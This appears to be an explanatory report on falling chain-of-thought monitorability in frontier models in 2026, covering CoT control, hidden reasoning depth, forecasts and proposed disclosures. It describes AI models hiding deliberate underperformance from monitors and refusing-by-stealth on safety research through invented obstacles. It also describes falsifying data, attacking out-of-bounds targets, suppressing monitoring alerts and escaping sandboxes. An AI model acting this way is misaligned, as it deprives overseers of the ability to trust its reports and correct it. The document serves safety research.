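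A maths problem in the middle of software work is easy to spot, though, and this monitor knew what to look for. Mowshowitz objects that a task can require a CoT without requiring any incriminating CoT. In his comparison, a revolutionary whose notebook the secret police will read can still use it for train times and prices, but must leave out the plot. An agent planning sabotage might likewise use its CoT for all the ordinary engineering and leave out only the motive. The result is good evidence against a hidden code for long calculations, but it is less reassuring about an agent whose harmful plan consists mainly of legitimate steps, the kind of sabotage that had worried Bronson Schoen earlier in the year.

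OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that it was better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. In an exercise by Apollo Research, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol did so in 36 of 100.

In 41% of Apollo's samples at one high reasoning setting, and 51% at the highest, Astra wrote that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. The test-awareness percentages come from reading the chain of thought, so a model that wrote down less could appear less suspicious of being tested even if it wasn't.

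### Control over the reasoning

The March 2026 study of CoT controllability had found that leading models could seldom shape their reasoning as instructed. Astra could. OpenAI compared CoTs of similar length because long ones are harder to control, and gave these success rates for CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | CoTs that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
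| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The increase appeared on all three sets of questions and all eight kinds of instruction. On its own test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol. The two sets of figures aren't comparable, but both show an increase. AISI also found that control fell sharply in longer reasoning.

Two of OpenAI's examples show that Astra can control both the style and the content of its CoT. In one, Astra was asked a physics question and told to alternate capital and small letters throughout its CoT. It wrote out a correct calculation in that style, and a monitor could read every step. In the other, Astra was asked which official had a certain nickname and told to think about anything else. Its CoT described sunlight on a desk and a mug near a window, with nothing about the question, and it then gave the right answer.

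The second example is more worrying for monitoring, but the model only had to recall a name, which required no written reasoning. Controlling a CoT the model doesn't need is a much weaker ability than controlling one it depends on. The sandbagging results are a better reason to take the new scores seriously, because Astra used the same kind of control there to hide something a monitor was meant to detect.

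AISI also found that Astra's raw chains of thought were more compressed than those of GPT-5.5 or Sol and contained more unclear phrases. It could generally follow the reasoning, and expected some of the odd phrases to make sense in context. It had preliminary evidence that the reasoning became less legible in later turns of a long task. Outsiders who depend on OpenAI's summaries may see even less of the reasoning, because up to 80% of the summaries were missing in AISI's long cybersecurity tests.

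Still, testers learned a good deal from what Astra wrote. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, AISI could see that Astra often considered whether a target was out of bounds before attacking it anyway, and that it sometimes recognised a reply as automated but went ahead as though a person had given permission.

### How far above the trend was Astra?

If Astra can evade a CoT monitor only on tasks it can do without writing, the size of those tasks matters a great deal. Researchers measure this with a no-CoT time horizon. They estimate how long each of many problems takes a person, record how often the model solves it with no written reasoning, and fit a curve to the results. With h as the horizon and k as the steepness of the curve, the predicted success rate on a problem that takes a person time t is

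p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ).

When t equals h, the success rate is 50%.

Greenblatt did early work on this measure and was later one of the co-authors of a larger study. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describe results for 14 models on 43 sets of problems, from maths and coding to steganography. They put GPT-5.5's horizon at about 3 minutes and found that the best models' horizon had doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. Their data ran to April 2026, about 140 days before Astra's release. Projecting forward from GPT-5.5 gives

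3 × 2^(140/373) ≈ 3.9 minutes.

The slow end of the interval gives 3.5 minutes and the fast end gives 5.4. AISI measured 3.6 minutes for Sol on competition maths, which fits the projection well. It measured 30.9 minutes for Astra.

That is about eight times the projected value, or three extra doublings. At the usual pace, models would have reached it around September 2029, or in late 2027 at the fast end of the interval. Ward and colleagues' own extrapolation was about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 by 2030.

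AISI warned that its figure for Astra might be too high because Astra may have seen some of the problems, or close copies, in training. A model that remembers an answer doesn't need to work it out, so its hidden reasoning would look longer than it is. AISI also had limited time for the tests.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, one of two independent efforts on this question, reran 37 of the earlier problem sets and met the opposite difficulty, that many were now too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them. Fitting a curve requires enough failures to show where success drops off. Astra had too few, so the fit gave an estimate of 2.5 hours, with an interval that had no useful upper limit. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets of problems that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to about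 19 minutes. Leaving out the sets that were too easy instead gave about 9 minutes.

Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, within a range of 8 minutes to an hour. The same post's summary describes this as in line with AISI's figure. But a critic in the comments pointed out that the result depends heavily on assuming Astra would fail every problem that takes a person two hours or more, and nobody knows that it would. With one imaginary set instead of ten, the middle estimate rises to more than an hour. It seems safer to say, as the critic did, that Astra has no well-defined horizon, and that if it had one it would probably be above 8 minutes.

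Astra's horizon also varied widely among the sets that allowed a separate estimate, from about 15 seconds on a number puzzle to more than 2 hours on a test of spotting sabotage from an agent's actions. On competition maths it was about 24 minutes, close to AISI's result, but contamination could have raised both because both used competition problems. The fitted curve is shallow. With h = 18.7 minutes and k = 0.554, from the fit with the imaginary sets, Astra reaches an 80% success rate only on problems that take a person about a minute and a half or less.

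Astra's accuracy on maths questions also rose from 77% to 89% when researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each question. This filler text was irrelevant to the questions, so Astra must have benefited from the extra computation it allowed. Lanham and colleagues had found no such benefit from filler in a 2023 model.

*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* deals with contamination more directly by using newly written questions in which each step depends on the one before. It also checked that the models reported no reasoning tokens. The questions below all end by asking for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of an inventor who has an airport named after him. They differ in how many steps it takes to find the airport.

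| Where the question starts | Astra correct | Sol correct |
|---|---|---|
| The airport's city, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The river, with a description of the city | 70% | 0% |
| Another city on the river | 62% | 4% |
| A description of that other city | 20% | 0% |

Across 24 prompts and 540 attempts per model, Astra never did worse than Sol. The samples are small and one person chose the questions, but a model can't have memorised answers to questions nobody had written yet, so contamination can't explain the whole jump. It could still explain part of the 30.9 minutes, because Astra failed some questions that people who know the facts could answer in under two minutes.

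Ward and colleagues thought 3 minutes of hidden reasoning might be enough to decide whether to comply with an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not to make long-term plans to gain power. They expected about 25 minutes to allow much more subversion. Astra may have reached that level more than three years early. However, the minutes measure difficulty, not planning. Answering an exam question in one's head is different from working out how to copy oneself to another computer, which takes many steps that depend on what happens along the way. The person who wrote the multi-hop questions guesses that simple sandbagging takes no more than three steps of hidden reasoning, and that escape or takeover would take a great many.

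### What caused the decline

OpenAI's explanation is that Astra is more capable. The system card reports that the model's control over its CoT rose together with its capability without a CoT. Korbak, who is now at OpenAI and was among those looking for the cause, said the two were strongly correlated across a few generations of models. The company was "fairly confident" that it hadn't put significant direct grading pressure on the CoT, and "quite confident" that architectural changes didn't account for the rise in control.

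The first part of this is plausible. OpenAI had already found that larger models tend to be harder to monitor than smaller ones of equal ability. But with only a few models to compare, we can't separate the effect of capability from the effects of everything else that changed between them. The researcher who wrote the multi-hop questions complained that "more intelligent" isn't an explanation, because something specific must allow a model to look up more facts and combine them without writing anything out.

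The other main suspected cause is recurrent depth, in which a model passes its activations through the same layers more than once. In the days before the release, the technology news site *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used the technique in Astra, citing a person with knowledge of the model's development. According to Kahn, OpenAI applied it to part of the architecture, and it made the model more efficient.

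Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and that monitorability was declining "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". If the first statement is accurate, these models don't carry their hidden state from one token to the next, which was the design that worried people most. A model that did so would build up far more depth than that over a long text.

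The Aether researchers set their threshold for neuralese at 10,000 major operations and counted 470 for Qwen3-235B, a conventional model. If GPT-4 were about as deep as Qwen3-235B, a model twice as deep as GPT-4 would do roughly 940.

Pachocki's figure compares Astra with a model from 2023, not with Sol, so it doesn't show how much depth OpenAI added between the two models whose monitorability differs. Depth may also be the wrong thing to measure. Suppose a question requires two facts, and the layers that can recall the second fact come before the layer where the first becomes available. An ordinary model gets only one pass through its layers, so it can't use the first fact to look up the second. A looped model can bring the first fact back to the earlier layers and look up the second, without having to compress anything into a single token. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*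 proposes this mechanism and argues that OpenAI should worry more about looping even within a factor of two. The mechanism fits the results on chained questions, but nobody outside OpenAI could test it.

According to Kahn, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping. The system card's discussion of causes refers only to "any architectural changes". OpenAI had not said which layers looped or how many times, and it had not published a comparison with an unlooped version of the model. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Raschka was still calling the architecture a rumour on 9 September.

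A third possibility is that training put pressure on the CoT without anyone noticing. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had already discovered such accidents. OpenAI's denial covers direct grading, and indirect pressure can also change a CoT, as Yan and Hewitt had found. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives three reasons for the decline, and one of them is close to this:

- Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, which blurs the boundary OpenAI had drawn around the CoT.
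- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining has made models much smarter without any written reasoning.

The essay calls CoT monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether alignment carries over to new situations, and says the company's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing". The first reason it gives differs slightly from the general-capability explanation, because a developer could in principle draw the boundary more carefully.

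According to the system card, Astra's control over its CoT rose during reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models. The architecture and pretraining don't change during that stage, so they might make the rise possible, but something in the reinforcement learning must have produced it. That could be practice at following instructions, supervision of messages that resemble reasoning, or an error nobody has found. A reward for using fewer tokens would help explain the short and empty CoTs, but OpenAI doesn't say in its discussion of causes whether it used one.

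Mowshowitz suggested another source, that pretraining data now contains many accounts of AI companies reading their models' chains of thought. He also noticed that the largest declines came in tests where the reasoning could count against the model. This may be a sign of concealment, but a model can often do those tests without much reasoning, so greater capability would produce much the same pattern.

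The symptoms may have different causes. Looping or better pretraining could explain why Astra can do more in its activations, and reinforcement learning could explain its control over what it writes. OpenAI could separate these causes by training smaller models that differ in one respect at a time, much as it had repeated GPT-5.4 Instant's training to measure the effect of an accidental grader.

OpenAI has little reason to prefer its own explanation, which is that monitorability falls as models become more capable. If that is true, every developer will face the same decline, whereas a company can remove a loop or correct a faulty reward.

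### How forecasters changed their minds

Most forecasters reacted to the report of recurrent depth before seeing the system card, and some then partly reversed themselves. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, called the news "very bad if true". He had expected that if advanced AI came soon, it would probably be misaligned, but that people would find plenty of evidence of this in the CoTs. He also said events were moving faster than in *AI 2027*, where neuralese arrives in March 2027. After Pachocki replied, Larsen called the clarification "great news" because the increase in hidden depth seemed minor.

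The correction was right, because nothing reported about Astra matches the neuralese and unreadable memory of the fictional model in *AI 2027*. However, the Manifold market that had given a 39% chance of latent reasoning by the start of 2027 counted any top model that repeats a block of layers as using latent reasoning. If the reports are accurate, Astra meets that condition, although its CoT remains mostly readable.

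Greenblatt's first reaction, also written before he saw the system card, was even stronger. He wrote that an architecture with opaque reasoning "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". In the same statement, he qualified this by saying that the amount of hidden reasoning seemed limited, so Astra would still depend on its CoT to some extent, and that his biggest concern was that OpenAI or others would scale the technique up.

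Several of the people who now disagreed had signed the July 2025 warning together. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki was one of them, and that the warning had asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. OpenAI reported Astra's monitorability in more detail than any earlier system card described here, and gave its reason for releasing the model anyway. The warning had also listed designs that reason in activations as a threat to monitoring, and OpenAI disclosed very little on that subject.

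Kokotajlo thanked Pachocki for speaking up and for "keeping the depth low for now", but still thought the industry was in something of a race to the bottom. He urged Pachocki to help set up a common standard with precise technical terms. Korbak wrote that the day a leading company trained a large recurrent language model would be one of the darkest in AI so far, and that "this day is not today". But he was deeply worried about the downward trend, and said that OpenAI had no good substitute for CoT monitoring.

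Others gave conditions that would change their minds. A researcher who posts as xuan thought people had overreacted, because looping only lets a model do somewhat more computation before each token. She would be more worried if Astra turned out to do the equivalent of about 100 passes per token, which she thought unlikely. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wasn't too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but called the risk of a slide towards many loops "super bad".

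Mowshowitz wrote that, as far as he could tell, no one had predicted a decline in monitorability this large. None of the forecasts covered here did. Korbak and colleagues had named the mechanisms in 2025 but gave no sizes or dates. Ward and colleagues gave numbers, but they were too low by a factor of about eight, if AISI's figure is roughly right. OpenAI's March study had found that reinforcement learning reduced a model's control over its CoT, but in Astra it increased that control. Schoen did better than most. He had argued in the spring that monitorability was already falling and that the tests were missing it, though he hadn't forecast an amount either.

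The surprise led to new forecasts, a few with dates. Mowshowitz predicted that if capability alone had caused the decline, CoT monitoring would be unlikely to survive another year without active improvement, and might not last six months. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon predicted that within a year, monitors based on a model's internal workings would be at least as good as CoT monitors in every respect. Greenblatt doubted this, and added that it could also come true if CoTs lost nearly all their value.

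OpenAI forecast that if later models showed similar declines, it would probably soon have "significantly reduced confidence" in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour with its current systems. It promised not to accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate that a model's alignment carries over to new situations, but it didn't say what the limit was.

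## October to December 2026: other developers' reports and the newest forecasts

OpenAI's explanation for Astra was that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. If that is right, other developers should see the same thing. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both reported a decline of some kind, though apparently a milder one. In November OpenAI published a study of the causes, in which it forecast that monitoring will keep getting harder.

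### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic found

Davies and Bearman, who reviewed developers' disclosures up to mid-October, quote Google DeepMind's report on its new Gemini 4 Argon. The company found Argon's monitorability "more challenging compared to past models", but called its chain of thought "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". "Spontaneous obfuscation" presumably means Argon disguising its reasoning without being told to, so the finding doesn't cover what Argon could do under instructions or after training.

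Google DeepMind also measured how well Argon could control its CoT. At similar CoT lengths, Argon showed no more control than Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier model in the family, whereas Astra showed nearly four times as much as its predecessor on OpenAI's test. Better control is therefore an unlikely reason for Argon's decline, though still a possible one. Short CoTs are easier to control, so if Argon writes shorter ones than Gemini 3.1 Pro did, it could have more control in ordinary use despite having no more at equal length.

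Anthropic raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. It reported that, under whichever prompt worked best, Mythos 5.1 had a little more control over its CoT than Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had accidentally exposed Mythos Preview's chains of thought to its reward programs, so the increase might be larger when measured against a model without that accident. A result for the best of several prompts also depends on how many prompts the testers tried.

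Some of Anthropic's results improved. Its automated behavioural audit scores unfaithful thinking. According to Davies and Bearman, the results up to Claude Sonnet 5.5 show some unfaithful thinking throughout, but less in the more powerful models. This counts against the simplest version of OpenAI's explanation, in which everything about the CoT gets worse as models become more capable. It doesn't refute the narrower claim about monitorability, because a model can write less without writing anything false. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic also compared monitors with and without access to the reasoning on SHADE-Arena, the test in which a model must complete a secret task unnoticed.

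Legibility may also vary across one company's models. When OpenAI reported a case of agents suppressing monitoring alerts, it printed "plain-language interpretations" beside excerpts from the sub-agents' CoTs. Davies and Bearman infer that readers would have struggled to understand the originals.

All three developers have reported some worsening in their strongest models, which makes it less likely that the decline comes from a mistake specific to Astra. But the reports match only in the direction of the change, and they don't establish a common cause.

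### Why the numbers don't line up

The developers use different definitions of legibility, tests of faithfulness and tasks for measuring how often a monitor catches misbehaviour. OpenAI's main score is an average over tests in which the model has no reason to hide. Anthropic reports how its monitors perform on collections of adversarial cases, plus two stealth tests. Google DeepMind uses one of those stealth tests, a version built on its own code, and decoy targets. Most of the tests are private, so outsiders can't run one company's test on another company's model.

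Even on identical transcripts, the choice of alarm threshold can change the result. Suppose a monitor gives each transcript a suspicion score. With a low threshold it catches 90% of the cheats and wrongly flags 10% of the honest runs, so its g-mean² is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With a high threshold it catches 60% and wrongly flags 1%, which gives 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.59. Another developer might publish only the share caught, so the same model and monitor could be reported as 0.81, 0.59, 90% or 60%.

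Monitoring results also depend on the monitor, and developers can restrict which monitors outsiders use. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian press report, says that OpenAI temporarily asked the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) to process its models' full CoTs only with OpenAI's own models. The institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

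For now, the only sound comparisons are between models that the same developer tested in the same way. They can reveal a decline across one developer's models, but they can't be used to rank developers.

### OpenAI's study of the causes

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published on 10 November, addressed the question the Astra system card had left open. Korbak worked on the study before leaving the company, and Pachocki was one of its senior authors. The study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

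The researchers looked at two proxies for monitorability. One was no-CoT capability, since a model that can do more without writing gives a monitor less to read. The other was CoT controllability, since a model that can shape its CoT could in principle keep things out of it. They then asked how four stages of development affected these proxies:

| What developers change | Effect OpenAI reported |
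|---|---|
| Pretraining that lowers perplexity | More no-CoT capability |
| Some changes of architecture | More no-CoT capability |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase controllability |
| Training on text written by models | Can increase controllability |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ).

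A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing between eight equally likely options each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. One plausible reason that lower perplexity correlates with hidden reasoning is that human writing contains many answers without their working, such as those at the back of a maths textbook. A model can get better at predicting these answers by memorising them or by doing more of the calculation in its activations.

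draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected evidence for the same link in December and found a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and the no-CoT capability of the models fine-tuned from it. The post asks all leading developers to publish this relationship, as OpenAI has done.

The split between the two halves of the table suggests that no-CoT capability and controllability may have partly different causes, although Korbak had said in September that they were strongly correlated across a few generations of models. They may have risen together because OpenAI was improving its pretraining and its reinforcement learning at the same time. If so, a developer might be able to reduce control over the CoT without giving up a more capable base model. The November results are consistent with OpenAI's September statement that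 architecture didn't account for the rise in *control*. But they also give some support to those who suspected Astra's architecture, because they indicate that some architectural changes make hidden reasoning more capable.

The finding on reinforcement learning seems to contradict OpenAI's March 2026 study, but that study's result came from one small open model whose reinforcement learning covered only maths. Model-written data could increase control because a model that has read many CoTs may treat its own CoT as another kind of text to write, though this is a guess.

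OpenAI concluded that CoT monitoring will get harder as developers build more intelligent models, while calling both proxies imperfect.

### Does perplexity give the forecast a date?

OpenAI has also published the perplexity of its base models, which makes the forecast a little more definite. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, began to fall with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2. It is lower still in an internal model that OpenAI hasn't released. If the relationship between perplexity and hidden reasoning holds, that model should be able to do more without a CoT than any model now available.

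The timing fits reasonably well. OpenAI saw little loss of monitorability while it trained o3 and GPT-5.1, when its base models were hardly improving, and a large loss in Astra, after they had started to improve quickly. But Ward and colleagues found that the best models' no-CoT time horizon had doubled about once a year since 2019, with no slowdown while OpenAI's base models were hardly improving. Either other companies' models kept the trend going, or something besides perplexity also raises no-CoT capability. There is also a problem with the data. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, is concerned that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it measured perplexity on a small amount of text.

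### From the proxies to monitorability

The proxies alone can't support the forecast, because they measure what models can do and the forecast depends on what models will do. No-CoT capability shows how much reasoning a model could leave out, but models often write down reasoning they don't need. Controllability shows whether a model can follow an instruction to shape its CoT. For that ability to reduce monitorability, the model would have to use it against a monitor and still complete the task.

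The evidence on controllability is mixed. Inc. Russia reports that in separate tests, OpenAI's more controllable models were no better at evading monitors, which is a fairly serious problem for using controllability as a proxy. Google DeepMind also found Argon harder to monitor, with no increase in control. But Astra has much more control than Sol and hid its deliberate failures far better when OpenAI told it to. Davies and Bearman call controllability "likely a strong prerequisite" for a model to actively undermine its CoT, which seems the right way to read these results. A model probably needs control to hide a plan by choice, but it may have control and still not hide one.

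No-CoT capability has better support, because a model can leave out a reason it doesn't need to write down without trying to hide it. An apparent case came to light in November. OpenAI's researchers had noticed Astra adding unnecessary prerequisites to safety research, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist or that it had created itself. Drawing on OpenAI's account, Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that in most of these sessions the CoT showed no obvious decision to underperform and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

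OpenAI then wrote matched coding tasks and presented some as safety research and others as capabilities work. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the tasks presented as safety research and about 16% on the others. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. Sol showed no such difference.

Marcus Williams of OpenAI thinks the simplest explanation is that Astra finds the tasks suspicious and doesn't want to refuse openly, and says there is no evidence of strategy. The CoTs contained some signs, but usually only a brief ethical doubt. This is close to Bronson Schoen's warning in the spring about work that is merely worse than it should be, with reasoning that looks ordinary. Such behaviour needs hardly any planning, so it fits the theory that monitors will first lose the ability to catch simple misbehaviour. It is not evidence that they can no longer catch misbehaviour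 that takes pages of reasoning.

Reading the CoT can also make a monitor worse. In a simulated security exercise described by Exame, AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor released in November, to look for violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it could also read the full CoT. Access to the CoT had helped in nearly all the earlier experiments.

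OpenAI's system card doesn't explain the result or give the number of transcripts, so one unusual batch could be responsible. The institute points to correlated failures, in which models from the same family share blind spots. A monitor might be more likely to accept a related model's justifications than an unrelated model's. If so, the loss comes from pairing two related models and a different monitor would do better, but this is hard to check because only OpenAI's models are allowed to read the text. Neither of OpenAI's proxies would have predicted this failure, because both concern the model that writes the CoT and not the one that reads it.

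Another problem is that nearly all of these measurements come from tests. In another OpenAI study from November, six models wrote that they might be under evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real coding work. We don't know whether this suspicion makes a CoT more or less informative, but the conditions differ enough that test scores may not carry over to ordinary use.

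### The forecasts on record

GPT-6.2 Astra gave the first chance to check the September forecasts. According to Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found it better than GPT-6 Astra at evading CoT monitoring in some tests, and more likely to show signs of recognising that it was being evaluated. The two models performed similarly on most alignment tests. Monitors that saw both the CoT and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. Most people had predicted a change in this direction, but "some tests" doesn't show how large it was.

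Mowshowitz called this "the expected baseline" and concluded that OpenAI's CoT monitoring already had little value where it matters, or soon would have little. His conclusion is stronger than the results support, because OpenAI's monitors don't have to rely on the CoT alone, and "where it matters" is hard to score.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release, warns about designs that developers might adopt next, including ones in which agents pass activations to each other instead of messages in words.

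| Forecast | Condition | When it can be checked |
|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz, September: CoT monitoring is unlikely to survive another year and may not last six months | Capability alone caused the decline, and nobody actively improves monitoring | March and September 2027 |
| roon, September: monitors that read a model's internals will be at least as good as CoT monitors | None | September 2027 |
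| OpenAI, September: "significantly reduced confidence" in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour | Later models decline as Astra did | OpenAI's next few system cards |
| Redwood Research, September: monitoring could rapidly become much harder | Developers adopt opaque recurrence, or let agents communicate in activations | No date |
| OpenAI, November: models will become harder to monitor through their CoT | Developers keep scaling towards more intelligent systems | No date or amount |

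Only two of these have dates, and neither has a probability. Manifold's April market on latent reasoning has both a date and a probability, but it counts repeated layers as latent reasoning, so its result for 2027 will depend largely on what OpenAI confirms about Astra's design.

Pachocki hasn't said when CoT monitoring will stop being useful. In his September essay, he makes the forecast of decline conditional on further scaling, because he promises that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". A company that kept that promise could stop the decline. Pachocki also thinks broader interventions are required, which suggests he doesn't expect one company's restraint to be enough.

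Korbak has described what would be lost, but he hasn't given a date either. OpenAI has since dismissed him, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, his co-author on the July 2025 warning. The company accuses them of breaking its policies and sharing sensitive information with an outside safety organisation, and denies that their safety concerns played any part in the dismissals. The Turkish site Webtekno reports in *İşten Çıkarılan 3 OpenAI Araştırmacısından Kritik Çağrı* that the three have called for CoT monitoring to continue, and that OpenAI says it wants this too.

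### Could developers win some of it back?

The most direct case for recovery comes from Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They propose an extra stage of training that rewards a CoT for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information, the amount by which reading the CoT reduces uncertainty about the output. For a prompt X, a CoT C and an output Y, it can be written as

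I(C; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C),

where H is uncertainty in bits. Suppose a model complies with a certain harmful request half the time and refuses half the time. Before reading the CoT, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty. If the CoT always makes the outcome clear, the observer has none left, and the CoT was worth 1 bit. If it lets the observer predict the outcome with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits remain and it was worth 0.53. A CoT that reads the same either way is worth nothing.

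The researchers tested this on three models they had deliberately made harder to monitor. One had learned to compress its CoT, another had learned to get past a monitor, and the third had been fine-tuned on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. Training models that hadn't been made harder to monitor this way also made it easier to predict unsafe responses from their CoTs.

The training doesn't use a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to defeat one. But the method still puts optimisation pressure on the CoT. Mutual information doesn't depend on whether a person can read the text, so a perfectly informative private code would get the highest reward. The reward also doesn't encourage a model to reveal a motive that has no effect on the output it is writing. This is probably less of a problem for the covert underperformance, because the motive did affect the work. Nobody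 has yet shown that the method works on a model like Astra, which may leave things out because it doesn't need to write them, rather than because training damaged its CoT.

OpenAI is also expanding monitoring that relies less on written reasoning. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system that starts with activation probes, which look for patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then review its reasoning and tool use, and agents investigate whole transcripts. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through this system, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the point where the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

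OpenAI already knew what had happened when it built that system, so the replay is an easy test. A real incident in September is better evidence. The system flagged a model's escape to the live internet within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But an escape is visible in the model's actions, and the layers would have more trouble with bad work on a safety project, where the actions look like ordinary mistakes.

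In *Suspicious Minds*, the lawyers Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) argue that developers shouldn't be free to trade scrutability for capability, because AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. If governments agreed, forecasts that assume developers will follow their commercial interests would need revising.

### Measuring hidden depth

To check forecasts about architecture, outsiders need a number that developers can disclose without revealing their designs. Redwood Research proposes using opaque serial depth, Google DeepMind's measure of hidden sequential steps.

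A simplified comparison of three models assumes roughly five major operations per layer. The first is an ordinary model with 60 layers. The second is a looped model with 10 opening layers, 40 middle layers that it runs three times, and 10 closing layers. Each writes a readable token after each full pass through its layers. The third is the same as the second, except that its middle block starts each token from its final state on the previous token.

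| Design | Layers on the longest hidden path | Operations | Multiple of the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60 | 300 | 1 |
| Looped | 10 + 3 × 40 + 10 = 140 | 700 | 2.3 |
| Looped, with its state carried over 1,000 tokens | 10 + 1,000 × 120 + 10 = 120,020 | 600,100 | About 2,000 |

The second and third models have the same number of layers and could write the same words, but only one has a connection that lets hidden computation continue from one token to the next. Measuring depth makes this difference obvious.

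Pachocki's statement that Astra's depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4" is a disclosure of this sort, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's design. Redwood Research suggests giving the figure as a multiple of an open model's depth, calculated by a published method, so that anyone can work out the baseline. Third parties could verify it without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report a false figure. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Including prototypes matters because a company is much more likely to abandon a design before it has spent heavily on scaling it up.

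Depth leaves out much of what affects hidden reasoning. Agents that share their stored activations could exchange a lot of hidden information with only a small increase in depth. And if OpenAI is right about perplexity, better pretraining can improve hidden reasoning without changing the depth, so the 60-layer model in the example would still score 300.

To cover such cases, Redwood Research suggests tracking no-CoT capability against overall capability, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test results on one scale. For example, if a 10-point overall gain had come with a 6-point no-CoT gain in the past, a new technique that brought gains of 10 and 7 would be roughly on trend. One that brought gains of 10 and 15 would add hidden reasoning out of proportion to everything else, whatever its depth. This would work only if the trend were fairly stable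 and the no-CoT tests included the abilities that matter for evading oversight.

Redwood Research also wants developers to run stress tests with outside review. Testers would give a model an ordinary task and a malicious one, first with a simple instruction not to get caught, then with an optimised prompt, then after fine-tuning it to succeed covertly. They would include fine-tuning because a model might deliberately do badly at evasion. Such tests are worth running because Astra could make itself harder to monitor when asked, but could not make itself easier to monitor.

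### Five disclosures

Davies and Bearman propose that developers report five things with each major model, one for each condition that CoT monitoring depends on. They checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already publish.

| Disclosure | What a developer would provide | What the three do now |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Raw CoTs and relevant architectural details, for qualified outsiders | Limited. METR has received raw CoTs under agreed terms, and Google DeepMind says it may grant access |
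| Naturalness | The average legibility score, from 0 to 4, for different kinds of task | All three report on legibility, but only Google DeepMind does so in the proposed form |
| Faithfulness | Tests for rationalisation, for text that only buys computing time and for hidden codes | Nobody reports a full set. Anthropic and OpenAI report different parts of one |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that evades the monitor | All three, on different tests |
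| Uplift | Monitoring results with the actions alone, the CoT alone and both | OpenAI and Google DeepMind report all three. Anthropic compares results with and without the reasoning |

Because the conditions form a chain, the scores can help to locate a fault. If legibility holds steady while faithfulness and detection both fall, that points to a break in the link between the text and the computation. AISI's strange result would also have shown up as a negative uplift figure. Davies and Bearman recommend including a scenario with biased reasoning in the uplift test.

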